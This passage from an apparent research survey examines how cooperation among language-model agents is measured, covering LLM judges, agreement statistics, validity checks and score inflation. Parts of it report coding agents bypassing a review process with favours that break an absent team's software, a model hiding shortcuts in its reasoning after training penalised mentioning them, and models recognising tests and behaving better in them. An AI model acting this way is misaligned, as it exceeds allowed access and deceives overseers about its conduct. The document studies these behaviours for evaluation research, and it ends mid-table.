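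The tester first writes a definition of cooperation, including what doesn't count. A judge, which can be a person or a large language model (an "LLM judge"), then uses the definition to label or score each transcript, ideally citing the passages that support the rating. The options should include "insufficient evidence" so that the judge doesn't have to guess. To check how reliable the judge is, the tester has several people independently label a sample of the same transcripts, then compares their labels with one another and with the judge's.

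Whether a transcript counts as cooperative depends largely on how the criterion is worded. Suppose the buyer's agent described earlier, which bargained the price down to 65 and left the seller a gain of only 5, stayed courteous throughout. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, define cooperation as coordinating actions with another agent for a mutually beneficial outcome. The sale fits this definition, since both sides gain. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, have a judge look for motives such as fairness and mutual benefit in the agent's stated reasoning, and the judge will find none if the agent wrote only about saving money. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), raters score a conversation's collaborativeness from 1 to 10, and they might give this one an 8 for courtesy alone.

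### Agreement beyond chance

Raters can agree often without being reliable. Gu and colleagues asked two reviewers whether the simulated opponents in their games behaved realistically. In one batch, both reviewers gave a definite answer for 25 episodes and agreed on 18 of them, or 72%. Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier for coding messages, corrects for agreement by chance. The published figures imply that one reviewer called 20 episodes realistic and the other 23, and that they never agreed that an episode was unrealistic. The chance agreement $p_e$ and kappa are therefore

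$$p_e = \frac{20}{25}\cdot\frac{23}{25} + \frac{5}{25}\cdot\frac{2}{25} = 0.752, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.72 - 0.752}{1 - 0.752} \approx -0.13.$$

The reviewers agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, though they may still have been careful. Both thought nearly every episode was realistic, so random labels in the same proportions would also have matched most of the time, and a few disagreements were enough to push kappa below zero. The same problem arose in *Sentipolis* (2026), a social simulation, where violations in one category were so rare that its agreement scores were uninformative.

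Checking a judge of cooperation therefore requires a sample with enough uncooperative transcripts. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits agents for collusion, used equal numbers of transcripts that its judge had scored low, medium and high. The judge matched the consensus of two annotators about as well as a third annotator did. But transcripts that differ a lot are easier to rank, so agreement could be lower on ordinary transcripts, which may be more alike.

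### Coordinating for mutual benefit

The Fig system takes a description of a behaviour and finds or writes text games in which agents might show it. It then changes the rules, opponents or instructions to create opportunities for that behaviour. Gu and colleagues used it to make 50 scenarios for cooperation. In one generated game, players contribute to shared contracts at a private cost and risk that nobody will match their contribution. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, played each scenario three times with the instruction to play to win.

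The definition also includes the clause "ordinary competent play alone does not qualify unless it meets this definition". This clause excludes nothing further, because play that doesn't meet the definition already doesn't count as cooperation.

The definition also doesn't require any temptation to defect. In one coalition game, an opponent proposes a split that profits both sides and keeps its word if the agent accepts. All 15 episodes counted as successful cooperation. Under Turner's definition, accepting such an offer is not cooperation if the agent couldn't have gained by refusing.

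The judge, GPT-6-Luna, decides separately whether an agent attempted cooperation, carried it out and achieved a mutual benefit. An attempt must be a concrete act, but it counts even if the other side rejects it. The models attempted cooperation in about 80% of episodes, compared with an average of 45% across all six behaviours that Gu and colleagues studied, which include deception, betrayal and sabotage.

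The models may have cooperated about as much without Fig's changes. For 16 of the scenarios, the researchers could compare the altered game with a matched control. The rate of attempted cooperation was 14.7 percentage points higher with the changes, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 35.1, which includes zero.

Judging success was harder, because the judge sometimes took "beneficial" to mean winning the game. In Avalon, a game with hidden roles, agents cooperated in 15 episodes, but the judge counted only two as successes. In most of the other 13, the cooperating player was later assassinated.

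A program also checks the game's records for signs of the behaviour, which counts as present if either the program or the judge finds it. The program can therefore catch cases the judge missed but can't remove the judge's false positives, so adding it can only raise the reported rate.

Gu and colleagues tailored the judge's criteria to each game, but this didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. In the 49 cases where both versions gave an answer, the tailored judge matched people's labels in 44 and the general one in 43. The tailored judge also more often failed to answer.

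### How often judges are wrong

People labelled whether the agent had attempted the behaviour in question in each of 57 cases. The general judge answered 56 of them and matched the human label in 49. The human labels were split almost evenly between yes and no, so chance agreement would be about 50%, which makes kappa about 0.75.

A judge that errs in one case out of eight can still distort the results badly. If it is equally likely to err in both directions, a true rate of 89% will appear as 80%, roughly the figure reported for cooperation. A true rate of 1% will appear as 13%, the figure reported for covert coordination, another of the six behaviours. The actual errors may be quite different, because Gu and colleagues report accuracy only for all six behaviours together.

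Pooling scores across qualities can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Sentipolis*, agreement between people and the LLM judge, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.83 for all qualities combined but no higher than 0.73 for any single quality. One likely reason is that people and the judge both give high marks for some qualities and low marks for others, which counts as agreement even if they can't tell a good agent from a bad one.

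Two other papers measured how well LLM judges match human judgments on related tasks. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used a four-stage judge to assess teams of agents, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) used a judge to label deceptive acts in social games.

| Source | What the judge rated | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Attempts at six behaviours | 85% of cases | 86% of cases |
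| *Lies We Can See* | Deceptive acts | Kappa 0.79 | Kappa 0.71 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four aspects of teamwork | Moderate to substantial | Kappa 0.51 to 0.73 |
| *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* | Collaborativeness, from 1 to 10 | Similar to the judge's | Rank correlation 0.59 |

The last row is the closest to a rating of cooperation. A rank correlation of 0.59 means the judge's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in people's rankings. People disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with the judge, so a better model may not help much, but a sharper definition of collaborativeness might.

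Judges seem to find some qualities much harder to rate than others in open-ended simulations. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) had three LLM judges rate agents navigating a simulated New York where some agents try to mislead others. The judges agreed fairly well on whether an agent took a sensible path to its destination (kappas of 0.62 to 0.76), but much less on how susceptible it was to manipulation (0.13 to 0.30). Rating cooperation is probably more like rating susceptibility to manipulation, since the judge has to work out how one agent's behaviour influenced another's.

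### Scoring actions, reasoning and messages separately

Xie and colleagues score three kinds of evidence separately rather than combining them in a single label. They had 11 models and 50 people play 24 games, ranging from a one-round prisoner's dilemma to the hidden-role game Werewolf. The games have known payoffs, but two of the three scores come from reading text, so testers could also use those two where payoffs are unknown.

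- **Actions.** A program calculates statistics for each game, such as how often a player cooperates or retaliates.
- **Reasoning.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads the short explanation that a player gives for each move and rates, among other things, its goodwill, self-interest, planning and intent to deceive.
- **Messages.** The same judge gives each message one of 15 labels, such as promise or threat, and rates its clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with the player's actions.

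In one episode, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could send a message before each move. Xie and colleagues scored Kimi's play from 0 to 100:

| Rounds | Actions | Prosocial motive | Self-interest | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

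Kimi cooperated until the last round and then defected. Its earlier moves gave no sign of this, but its stated reasons had become more selfish, and its messages had stayed friendly while committing it to less. A selfish planner would make the same ten moves against a partner that reciprocates, so the reasons and messages contain information that the moves don't. This is a single episode chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often stated reasons predict defection.

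The instructions also weaken the evidence about motives. The instructions for every model were to maximise its own total payoff and to explain why its chosen action did so. A model that gave selfish reasons was therefore following instructions. The required format also puts the explanation after the action, so the explanation may justify a choice the model had already made.

The action score also measures things other than cooperation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects scores 47 out of 100, partly because it gets full marks for retaliating and for never changing its behaviour. In the one-round version, the same program has a published score of 61, although the formula allows it at most 50. The limit is 50 because two of the formula's four equally weighted parts reward cooperation, and the program gets nothing for either.

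Xie and colleagues conclude that people's actions, reasoning and messages are much more consistent with one another than models' are. Their results for Kuhn poker, a simple card game, support this. But in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, four of the eleven models were more consistent than people, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent.

A model's scores can be inconsistent without bad faith. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 97 for reasoning in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but only 72 for messages. The reasoning score depends on foresight and attention to the opponent as well as goodwill, so a model that plans well but communicates badly can have such a gap. An agent can also be consistent without being cooperative, for example if it openly plans to defect, announces it and does it.

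### Stated reasons and friendly words

Xie and colleagues present their reasoning score as a measure of stated reasoning only, because a model's explanation may not reflect the process that produced its choice. They argue that a mismatch between reasoning and action is still useful to detect, since a model that claims to be cooperating while it defects needs attention whatever the cause. A match is weaker evidence because a model may give kind reasons for something it would have done anyway, and training can change a model's written reasoning without changing what it does.

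Friendly messages can mislead a judge in a similar way. The message judge compares each message mainly with the player's action in the same round and recent behaviour. If a player cooperates in round nine while promising to cooperate to the end, the promise looks consistent, even if the player defects in round ten. To catch this, a tester has to count broken promises afterwards, which Xie and colleagues also do.

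Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, measured how often supportive words came with help. They studied pairs of coding agents in which one needed a change to a file that the other owned. In their main experiment, the owner made the change in 47% of tasks. In another 19%, it endorsed the request but changed nothing. A judge that counted supportive messages as help would have reported a help rate of 66%.

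An LLM judge may also favour models similar to itself. In Xie and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the players, and its messages had the highest average score at all four levels of difficulty, above those of the human players. Its messages may have been better than the others. Xie and colleagues found no statistically significant favouritism, and a second judge model gave the same main results, but they publish no figures for these checks.

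LLM judges may share the same biases, so adding more of them is not a sufficient safeguard. In *Sentipolis*, the rankings of different LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.90, which shows that the judges were interchangeable but doesn't establish that their rankings were right. A more direct test is to have people rate transcripts from every model without knowing which model produced them, then check whether the LLM judge's errors tend to favour models from its own family.

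### Helping a peer at others' expense

A judge can read a transcript correctly and still miss harm to people who don't appear in it. The coding agents studied by Choudhury and colleagues had separate tasks and no shared reward. If one agent needed a change in another's files, a reviewer was supposed to handle it. When the reviewer was unavailable, agents often did each other favours outside this process, though nobody had told them to help and the helper gained nothing. At least one favour occurred in 59% of the runs with synthetic code and 95% of the runs with real code.

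In some of the synthetic tasks, the obvious change would break an absent team's software. On these trap tasks, 44% of the favours harmed that team, although a harmless alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours in about 29% of all tasks and almost never caused harm. For the other three models, 25% to 75% of favours on the trap tasks did harm, depending on the model and the tasks it had seen before.

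These records look like good cooperation to a tester who asks whether the agents helped each other. But for the people who rely on the review, every favour is a failure, even a harmless one. Under Turner's definition, even a harmful favour isn't a defection, because the helper gains nothing. The messages alone may not reveal the harm. Choudhury and colleagues tested for it by undoing each favour and checking whether the absent team's software worked again.

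More cooperation with a peer can therefore mean less cooperation with the organisation. In another experiment with GPT-6-Luna, agents did favours in 86% of tasks by default. When the researchers told agents to change only what their own tasks required, the favours stopped. The owners still completed their tasks, but the agents that needed help failed theirs because the reviewer stayed unavailable. A tester who scored only the help between agents would have recorded a collapse in cooperation, even though the agents were now following the workflow.

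When agents learned that earlier changes had broken something, the share of harmful favours on trap tasks fell from 44% to between 21% and 26%, while the number of favours rose slightly. The agents took more care not to harm the absent team but showed no more respect for the review. A single cooperation score can't show both results, so the judge needs to rate an agent's conduct towards each affected party separately.

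## Whether the measures capture cooperation

Three of psychologists' standard checks of construct validity suit cooperation scores. Different measures of the same behaviour should give similar results, the score shouldn't just reflect general ability, and it should predict what the agent does outside the test.

### Three rules for labelling the same runs

Measures of cooperation can disagree even in a prisoner's dilemma, where every action is labeled as cooperation or defection. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) had pairs of Q-learning programs play the game repeatedly, each remembering only the previous round. The programs never settled on one strategy because they never stopped experimenting, and Meylahn and Schäfer examined how much of the time they cooperated.

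Meylahn and Schäfer derived a formula to predict, from the payoffs and the learning settings, when cooperation would dominate. It compares the stability of constant defection with that of "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. To do so, they had to decide which outcomes to call cooperative, and they compared three rules based on the players' moves:

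| An outcome is cooperative if | Formula's score |
|---|---|
| Both players defect in less than half of the rounds | About 0.95 |
| Both players cooperate in at least half of the rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Both players cooperate more than half as often as two win-stay, lose-shift players would | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The score is a macro F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and at most 0.5 for a formula that always gives the same answer. All three rows use the same predictions, so the scores can differ this much only if the rules label many outcomes differently.

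Suppose two players both cooperate in 40% of rounds, both defect in 25%, and make different moves in the other 35%. This pair counts as cooperative under the rule about mutual defection but not under the rule about mutual cooperation. If each player moves at random a fifth of the time, two win-stay, lose-shift players would both cooperate in about 67% of rounds. The last rule then requires mutual cooperation in only 33% of rounds, so the pair also counts as cooperative under that rule.

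The rules differ mainly in how they treat rounds in which one player exploits the other. Such rounds were common near the formula's boundary and in the region where it predicted cooperation, and the two players were exploited about equally often. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, players who take turns exploiting each other average 2 points each, halfway between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. This could reasonably be called partial cooperation, which a yes-or-no label cannot represent.

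Meylahn and Schäfer seem right to conclude that their formula identifies when learners move away from mutual defection but is less good at identifying full cooperation. The score for the rule based on win-stay, lose-shift supports the formula less than it appears to, because the formula was built around the same strategy.

### The double catch under five measures

Without labelled actions, measures can differ even more. The table shows the full-year results of five of the methods for the earlier fishery case in which the fifth fisher takes twenty tons instead of ten in the first month.

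| Measure | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural threshold (defecting if over ten tons in more than 20% of months) | Defecting | It exceeded ten tons in one of the four months fished, or 25% |
| Group survival | Failure | The lake collapses in month four |
| Turner's definition | Mistake, not defection | The fisher lands 44 tons instead of 120, so it gains nothing |
| Selfish planner | Very uncooperative (−344) | The others land 136 tons in total, compared with 480 alongside a selfish planner |
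| Transcript judge | Depends on what the fisher wrote | It may have planned to grab fish first, or misread the limit |

If the double catch comes in month nine instead, Turner's definition counts it as a defection and the planner score is −24, so the two agree. The threshold no longer gives the fisher a label, because one month in twelve is only 8%. If it comes in month ten, Turner's definition doesn't count it as a defection and the planner score is zero, but a judge could still object if the fisher had promised to take ten tons.

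Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things, such as the agent's own gain, the effect on the others or the fate of the group. Reporting that the catch in month one left the fisher 76 tons worse off and the others 344 tons worse off is more informative than choosing one of the five verdicts. The fisher did serious harm without gaining anything, which suggests incompetence or spite more than greed.

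### Cooperation and general ability

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear tendency for more capable models to score higher on cooperation. They would consistently do so if the scores only measured ability. The researchers wrote 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each structured as a simple two-player game, and had fifteen models play both sides. In one scenario, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice.

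In the scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 made the choice that was best for both players together 98% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro only 9%. Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, did so 77% of the time. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on 38 games and reached the conclusion in its title. That result would be unlikely if competitive rationality and cooperation were the same ability.

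Competence can still affect the scores, even if their link with ability is weak. A small model may cooperate because it doesn't notice the temptation to defect. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six economic games. Some of the smallest models chose numbers close to the maximum of ten whatever the game. This made them look selfish in a game about taking tokens from a common pool, and highly cooperative in one about putting effort into a joint task. In a third game, they contributed around nine tokens a round when about one each was enough. A tester who had used only the effort game would have mistaken this habit for cooperation.

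One way to separate the two is the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, in which agents lost nothing by sharing and a program took over one half of the exchange. Another is to include games where the cooperative choice is sometimes a high number and sometimes a low one.

### The same game in different words

A score that reflects a stable tendency should also stay about the same when the wording changes. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) combined four games with five settings, such as a business meeting and a chat between friends. GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game, while GPT-4's depended more on the game. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones are sensitive to wording too.

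In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The researchers multiplied all the payoffs by a single number, which they varied from 0.01 to 1,000. This should have no effect, because it is like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars. But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% depending on the multiplier, and Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 37% to 45%.

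Each model also received the instruction "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". With the two smallest multipliers, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen3 and Grok did so with larger multipliers as well.

Misreading the game could explain this reversal. The payoffs were penalties, which the players were supposed to minimise:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
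|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | 6 | 0 |
| **Player chooses B** | 10 | 2 |

Option A is defection, because it gives the player a lower penalty whatever the other player does. But if a model mistakes the penalties for rewards, B becomes the selfish choice, since its numbers are higher (10 against 6, and 2 against 0). This error would make selfish models score as cooperative and cooperative models score as defectors. Han and colleagues didn't establish why the reversal happened, but the Chinese and Arabic prompts encouraged this mistake by telling models to maximise a reward.

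Wording matters in richer scenarios as well. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the share of choices that were best for both players fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Some models, including the GPT-5 models, dropped by 15 to 30 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. When given the numbers without a story, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

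These results are harder to interpret than the ones from rescaling, because a story can change what is at stake. A model that limits autonomous weapons may do so because of the risk to civilians, which isn't in the payoff matrix. Cooperating in the story and defecting when given only the numbers would then be consistent.

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested how well a model's behaviour under some wordings of a game predicts its behaviour under others. They wrote 40 versions of each of seven games that differed in wording but not in payoffs. Using some of the versions, they fitted a formula that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs, and compared it with a formula fitted to a held-back version. Their measure is the largest change that swapping one formula for the other could make to any score that runs from 0 to 1.

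The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.46 for public goods games and 0.53 for games of trust. So behaviour transferred worst in the kinds of game that researchers use to measure cooperation. These are worst-case figures, however. On average, the wording a model had seen explained only another 3 to 8 percentage points of the variation in its choices. The main tests also used fairly weak models, such as GPT-4.1-nano. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did better than most, but the researchers didn't test it on public goods or trust games.

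A ranking of models may stay the same when a change of wording alters their cooperation rates. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a public goods game as a community project. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more than in the original version, but still much less than Llama-3.3-70B. This retelling was run only once, so the evidence is limited. Measuring the cooperation rate itself requires testing many wordings and reporting how much the results vary.

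### Predicting behaviour outside the game

No published study seems to have tested whether a language model's cooperation score in games predicts how cooperatively it behaves in realistic agent tasks. It may not, since single games are poor predictors of everyday helping even among people.

The closest attempt is by Kumar and colleagues, who compared models' choices in the six games with their work in research teams. Four teams of two or three agents, all running on the same model, shared a budget to analyse a dataset and write a report. An LLM judge scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers adjusted for model size and results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

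They conclude that behaviour in games predicts how well the teams perform. But more cooperative play often went with worse reports:

| More cooperative choice in the game | More accurate? | Higher quality? | More complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort on a joint task | Yes | No | No |
| More tokens for one's own group | No | Yes | No |
| Taking less from a common pool | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Taking less when players can punish one another | No | Yes | No |

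The table leaves out two games in which a higher number doesn't consistently mean more cooperation or less. In one, workers draw on a shared pool to do their part of a job, which leaves them worse off individually. The job succeeds if everyone draws six units but fails if everyone draws five. Models that drew less produced better reports, but drawing less is good for the group only up to a point.

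The two common-pool games are nearly the same, yet their scores relate to accuracy and quality in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to how models respond to the threat of punishment. The difference could also be a statistical artefact, because a model's choices in two such similar games are probably closely correlated, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The published uncertainty is probably also too small. The analysis treats 3,473 combinations of model and conditions as separate evidence, but each model has only one set of game scores, so there are only 41 models to compare.

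Even a clear result wouldn't have settled the question, because the outcome measured was the quality of the report. All the agents were working towards the same report, so they had little temptation to defect. A better test would score the same models in games, then place them in tasks where helping another agent means giving up something of their own, such as part of their budget, and record how often they help.

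### Measuring properties instead of scenarios

Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that problems like these make scores from whole scenarios weak evidence about real-world behaviour. Simple scenarios are easy to score but hard to generalise from, and in complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from reasoning ability. Models react to irrelevant framing, and the classic games are probably in their training data. They may also detect that they are being tested. Her most worrying point is that an agent may cooperate only because it isn't yet good at pursuing its own goals, which would give false reassurance about more capable successors.

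She proposes measuring the properties that make agents cooperate or fail to, and sorts them into five clusters:

| Cluster | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Altruism, spite, patience |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting others' responses, judging whom to trust |
| Communication and commitments | Keeping promises, deception, making threats |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Following norms, punishing those who break them |
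| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Consistency, finding mutual gains, resisting exploitation |

This requires two kinds of research. One examines how a property affects what happens when agents interact. Tilli's example is GovSim's warning about what would happen if everyone overfished, though the warning may have worked partly by doing some of the arithmetic for the agents. The other examines whether an agent has a given property. Her example is a set of questions by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues about Newcomb-like problems, such as how to act when somebody has already predicted your choice.

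Some properties seem easier to isolate. A tester could check for spite by letting an agent pay one dollar to destroy three dollars of a stranger's earnings, with no reputation or future dealings at stake. To check whether an agent keeps commitments, the tester could have a buyer's agent promise to pay 80 for some goods, then offer it the same goods from another seller for 75, 70 or 60. The price at which it breaks its promise measures how much the agent values keeping it. Both tests are easy to repeat with different wordings and amounts.

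A high score isn't always desirable. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because others can exploit an agent that always cooperates. Its companion page, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, notes that many of the relevant abilities are dual-use. Persuasion, for example, can help an agent reach a fair deal or an unfair one.

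Tilli concedes that the approach may be sensitive to exactly how researchers specify the properties. If they overlooked or misdefined an important one, their earlier results may lose much of their value. The properties also overlap, and an agent may show one in some groups but not others.

Whole scenarios are still worth testing because a failure to cooperate can arise from the combination of two agents. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 100 and the seller's costs are 60. The buyer thinks it fair to split the gain equally, at a price of 80, while the seller thinks a fair price is cost plus half, which is 90. Both may be honest, patient and free of spite, and still fail to make a deal. Separate tests of those properties would not have revealed the problem.

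The setting can matter just as much, as it did in Borah's experiment for groups of GPT-5 copies when one copy was king. Tests of single properties also have the problem of wording, since they too rely on prompts that a model can misread.

Tilli would still use scenarios to check predictions. A tester could measure how reliably several models keep promises, use the results to predict which pairs will sustain an agreement, and then run the negotiations. If pairs of models that reliably keep promises still fail to sustain agreements, the list of properties is missing something.

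## How a cooperation score can be raised without cooperation

Once developers compare their models by a cooperation score, they have a reason to raise it. The score can rise without any change in how the agents treat one another. Developers may tune an agent to a particular benchmark. Training may reward a proxy for cooperation instead of cooperation itself. The agent may also recognise a test and behave better there than elsewhere. Only tuning requires a deliberate choice, so a developer acting in good faith can still get an inflated score.

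### A perfect score from one line of code

Five agents can solve GovSim's fishery with a one-line rule: each month, ask for a tenth of the stock. Together they take half the fish, and the other half doubles to restore the stock. The stock lasts all twelve months, the group catches the maximum of 600 tons, and every agent catches the same amount. By GovSim's formulas, these agents score perfectly on survival, efficiency and equality, with no over-use.

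The rule takes no account of what the other fishers do. It works because there are exactly five of them and they all follow it.

| Who fishes | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents with the rule | 12 | 100% | 1 |
| Three agents with the rule | 12 | 60% | 1 |
| Ten agents with the rule | 1 | 17% | 1 |
| Four with the rule, one that takes a fifth of the stock | 12 | 47% | 0.87 |
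| Four with the rule, one that takes 60 tons | 1 | 17% | 0.6 |

A very greedy partner exposes the rule immediately, because the other four still take their 40 tons and the lake is empty after a month. A partner that takes a fifth of the stock each month is easier to miss, because the lake shrinks steadily but still holds almost nine tons in month twelve, above the five-ton limit for collapse. The group's survival score is perfect even though it has lost more than half of its catch.

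Agents that can talk can object or negotiate, unlike agents with a fixed rule. In one of the runs where Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer, for example, the other agents persuaded it to take less.

A developer could give an agent a rule for how much to harvest with one sentence in the prompt. A model may also have learned the rule in training, since GovSim's code is public. Teams of identical agents hide this, because the rule is never tested against agents that behave differently. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with a single model in each team, for the good reason that this keeps differences in ability from affecting the results. It also combines GovSim's measures into one score that gives most weight to survival and low over-use. Five agents that each asked for one ton a month would score perfectly on both while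 catching a tenth of what the lake could supply.

### What the Melting Pot winners were good at

The Melting Pot contest shows how this can happen. The organisers tested up to three final entries from each of 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results and found that high scores were only partly associated with prosocial abilities.

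The organisers had already marked which of 16 cooperative demands, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, each scenario made. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept the seven demands that went with lower scores, since a demand should make a scenario harder. For each entry they then estimated an ability $\theta_j$ for every demand $j$, and a "base chance" $\rho$ that applies when a demand is absent. The predicted score in scenario $i$ is

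$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\,\rho + \delta_{ij}\,\theta_j\right],$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 for reciprocity. Its predicted score is $0.95^7 = 0.70$ in a scenario with none of the demands, but only $0.95^6 \times 0.5 = 0.37$ in one that demands reciprocity.

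High-scoring entries were stronger in some abilities, but the entries didn't differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. Some low scorers were better than some high scorers at reciprocating, following conventions and dealing with prosocial newcomers. The high scorers were also significantly more likely to do well when a scenario made none of these demands. The winner's developers had written its policy by hand for each world, and several entries with learned policies showed the same pattern. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries plausibly gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no extra reward, and so exploited a weakness in the contest.

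The analysis is stronger evidence that the contest score mixes cooperation with other skills than that the winners were uncooperative. The base chance covers everything the seven demands leave out, which may include other forms of cooperation. The researchers may also have removed some of the top entries' cooperative abilities from the analysis when they dropped the demands that went with higher scores. They acknowledge this, and add that some demands appeared in too few scenarios to separate the entries.

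### Training that changes the words

Suppose a developer trains a negotiating agent with a judge that lowers the agent's reward whenever its reasoning sounds selfish. The agent can get a higher reward either by becoming less selfish or by writing less about its selfish plans.

Google found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

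*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to how often the model used words associated with shortcuts, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

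A judge that searched this model's reasoning for shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. The run was small, separate from any production model, and did not test cooperation, since the shortcuts were ways for one model to get credit for a task. But a penalty on selfish reasoning could plausibly have the same effect, so a rating of an agent's stated motives is hard to interpret unless the tester knows whether training rewarded or penalised what the agent wrote.

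Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not prevent training from changing what the reasoning mentions. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, describes toy experiments in which models penalised for mentioning something in their answers also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

Rewarding actions instead of words can also reward uncooperative behaviour. In the orchard simulated by Perolat and colleagues, agents that had stopped firing their beams at each other still stripped the trees, so a reward for not firing would have gone to agents that were depleting a shared resource. Similarly, a reward for favours between coding agents would also reward the favours that broke an absent team's software.

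Training can also teach an agent to recognise when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the test.

### Recognising a test

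Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a higher "test" score to a randomly chosen test transcript than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer Anthropic's latest model, so current models may do better still.

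These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice unprompted. They also don't show that the models behave differently. Most of the transcripts are chats, question-and-answer tests and coding sessions, so negotiations between agents could be easier or harder to recognise.

If an agent cooperates more when it suspects a test, its test score will overstate its cooperation, but by less if it also mistakes real tasks for tests. In one comparison, six models gave real coding transcripts an average "test" score of about 0.5. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 80% of tests and 50% of real tasks, and that it always cooperates when suspicious but only half the time otherwise. It will cooperate in 90% of tests and 75% of real tasks, so the test overstates its cooperation by 15 percentage points. If the agent could tell tests from real tasks perfectly, the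 gap would be 50 points.

*The Evaluation Differential* uses its title as the name for this kind of gap, the difference between a model's behaviour when it recognises a test and its behaviour when the same task looks like ordinary use. The paper also describes an incident in which Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research benchmark, guessed which benchmark it was taking. In a post on Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya write that awareness of a test has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Those evaluations were for other kinds of misconduct, so the effect on cooperation may differ in size.

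In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) measured how much cooperation depends on a game looking familiar. Copies of a model played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and gave only their choices, without reasoning first. The researchers then changed how the game looked. The table shows how often three models cooperated.

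| Version of the game | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
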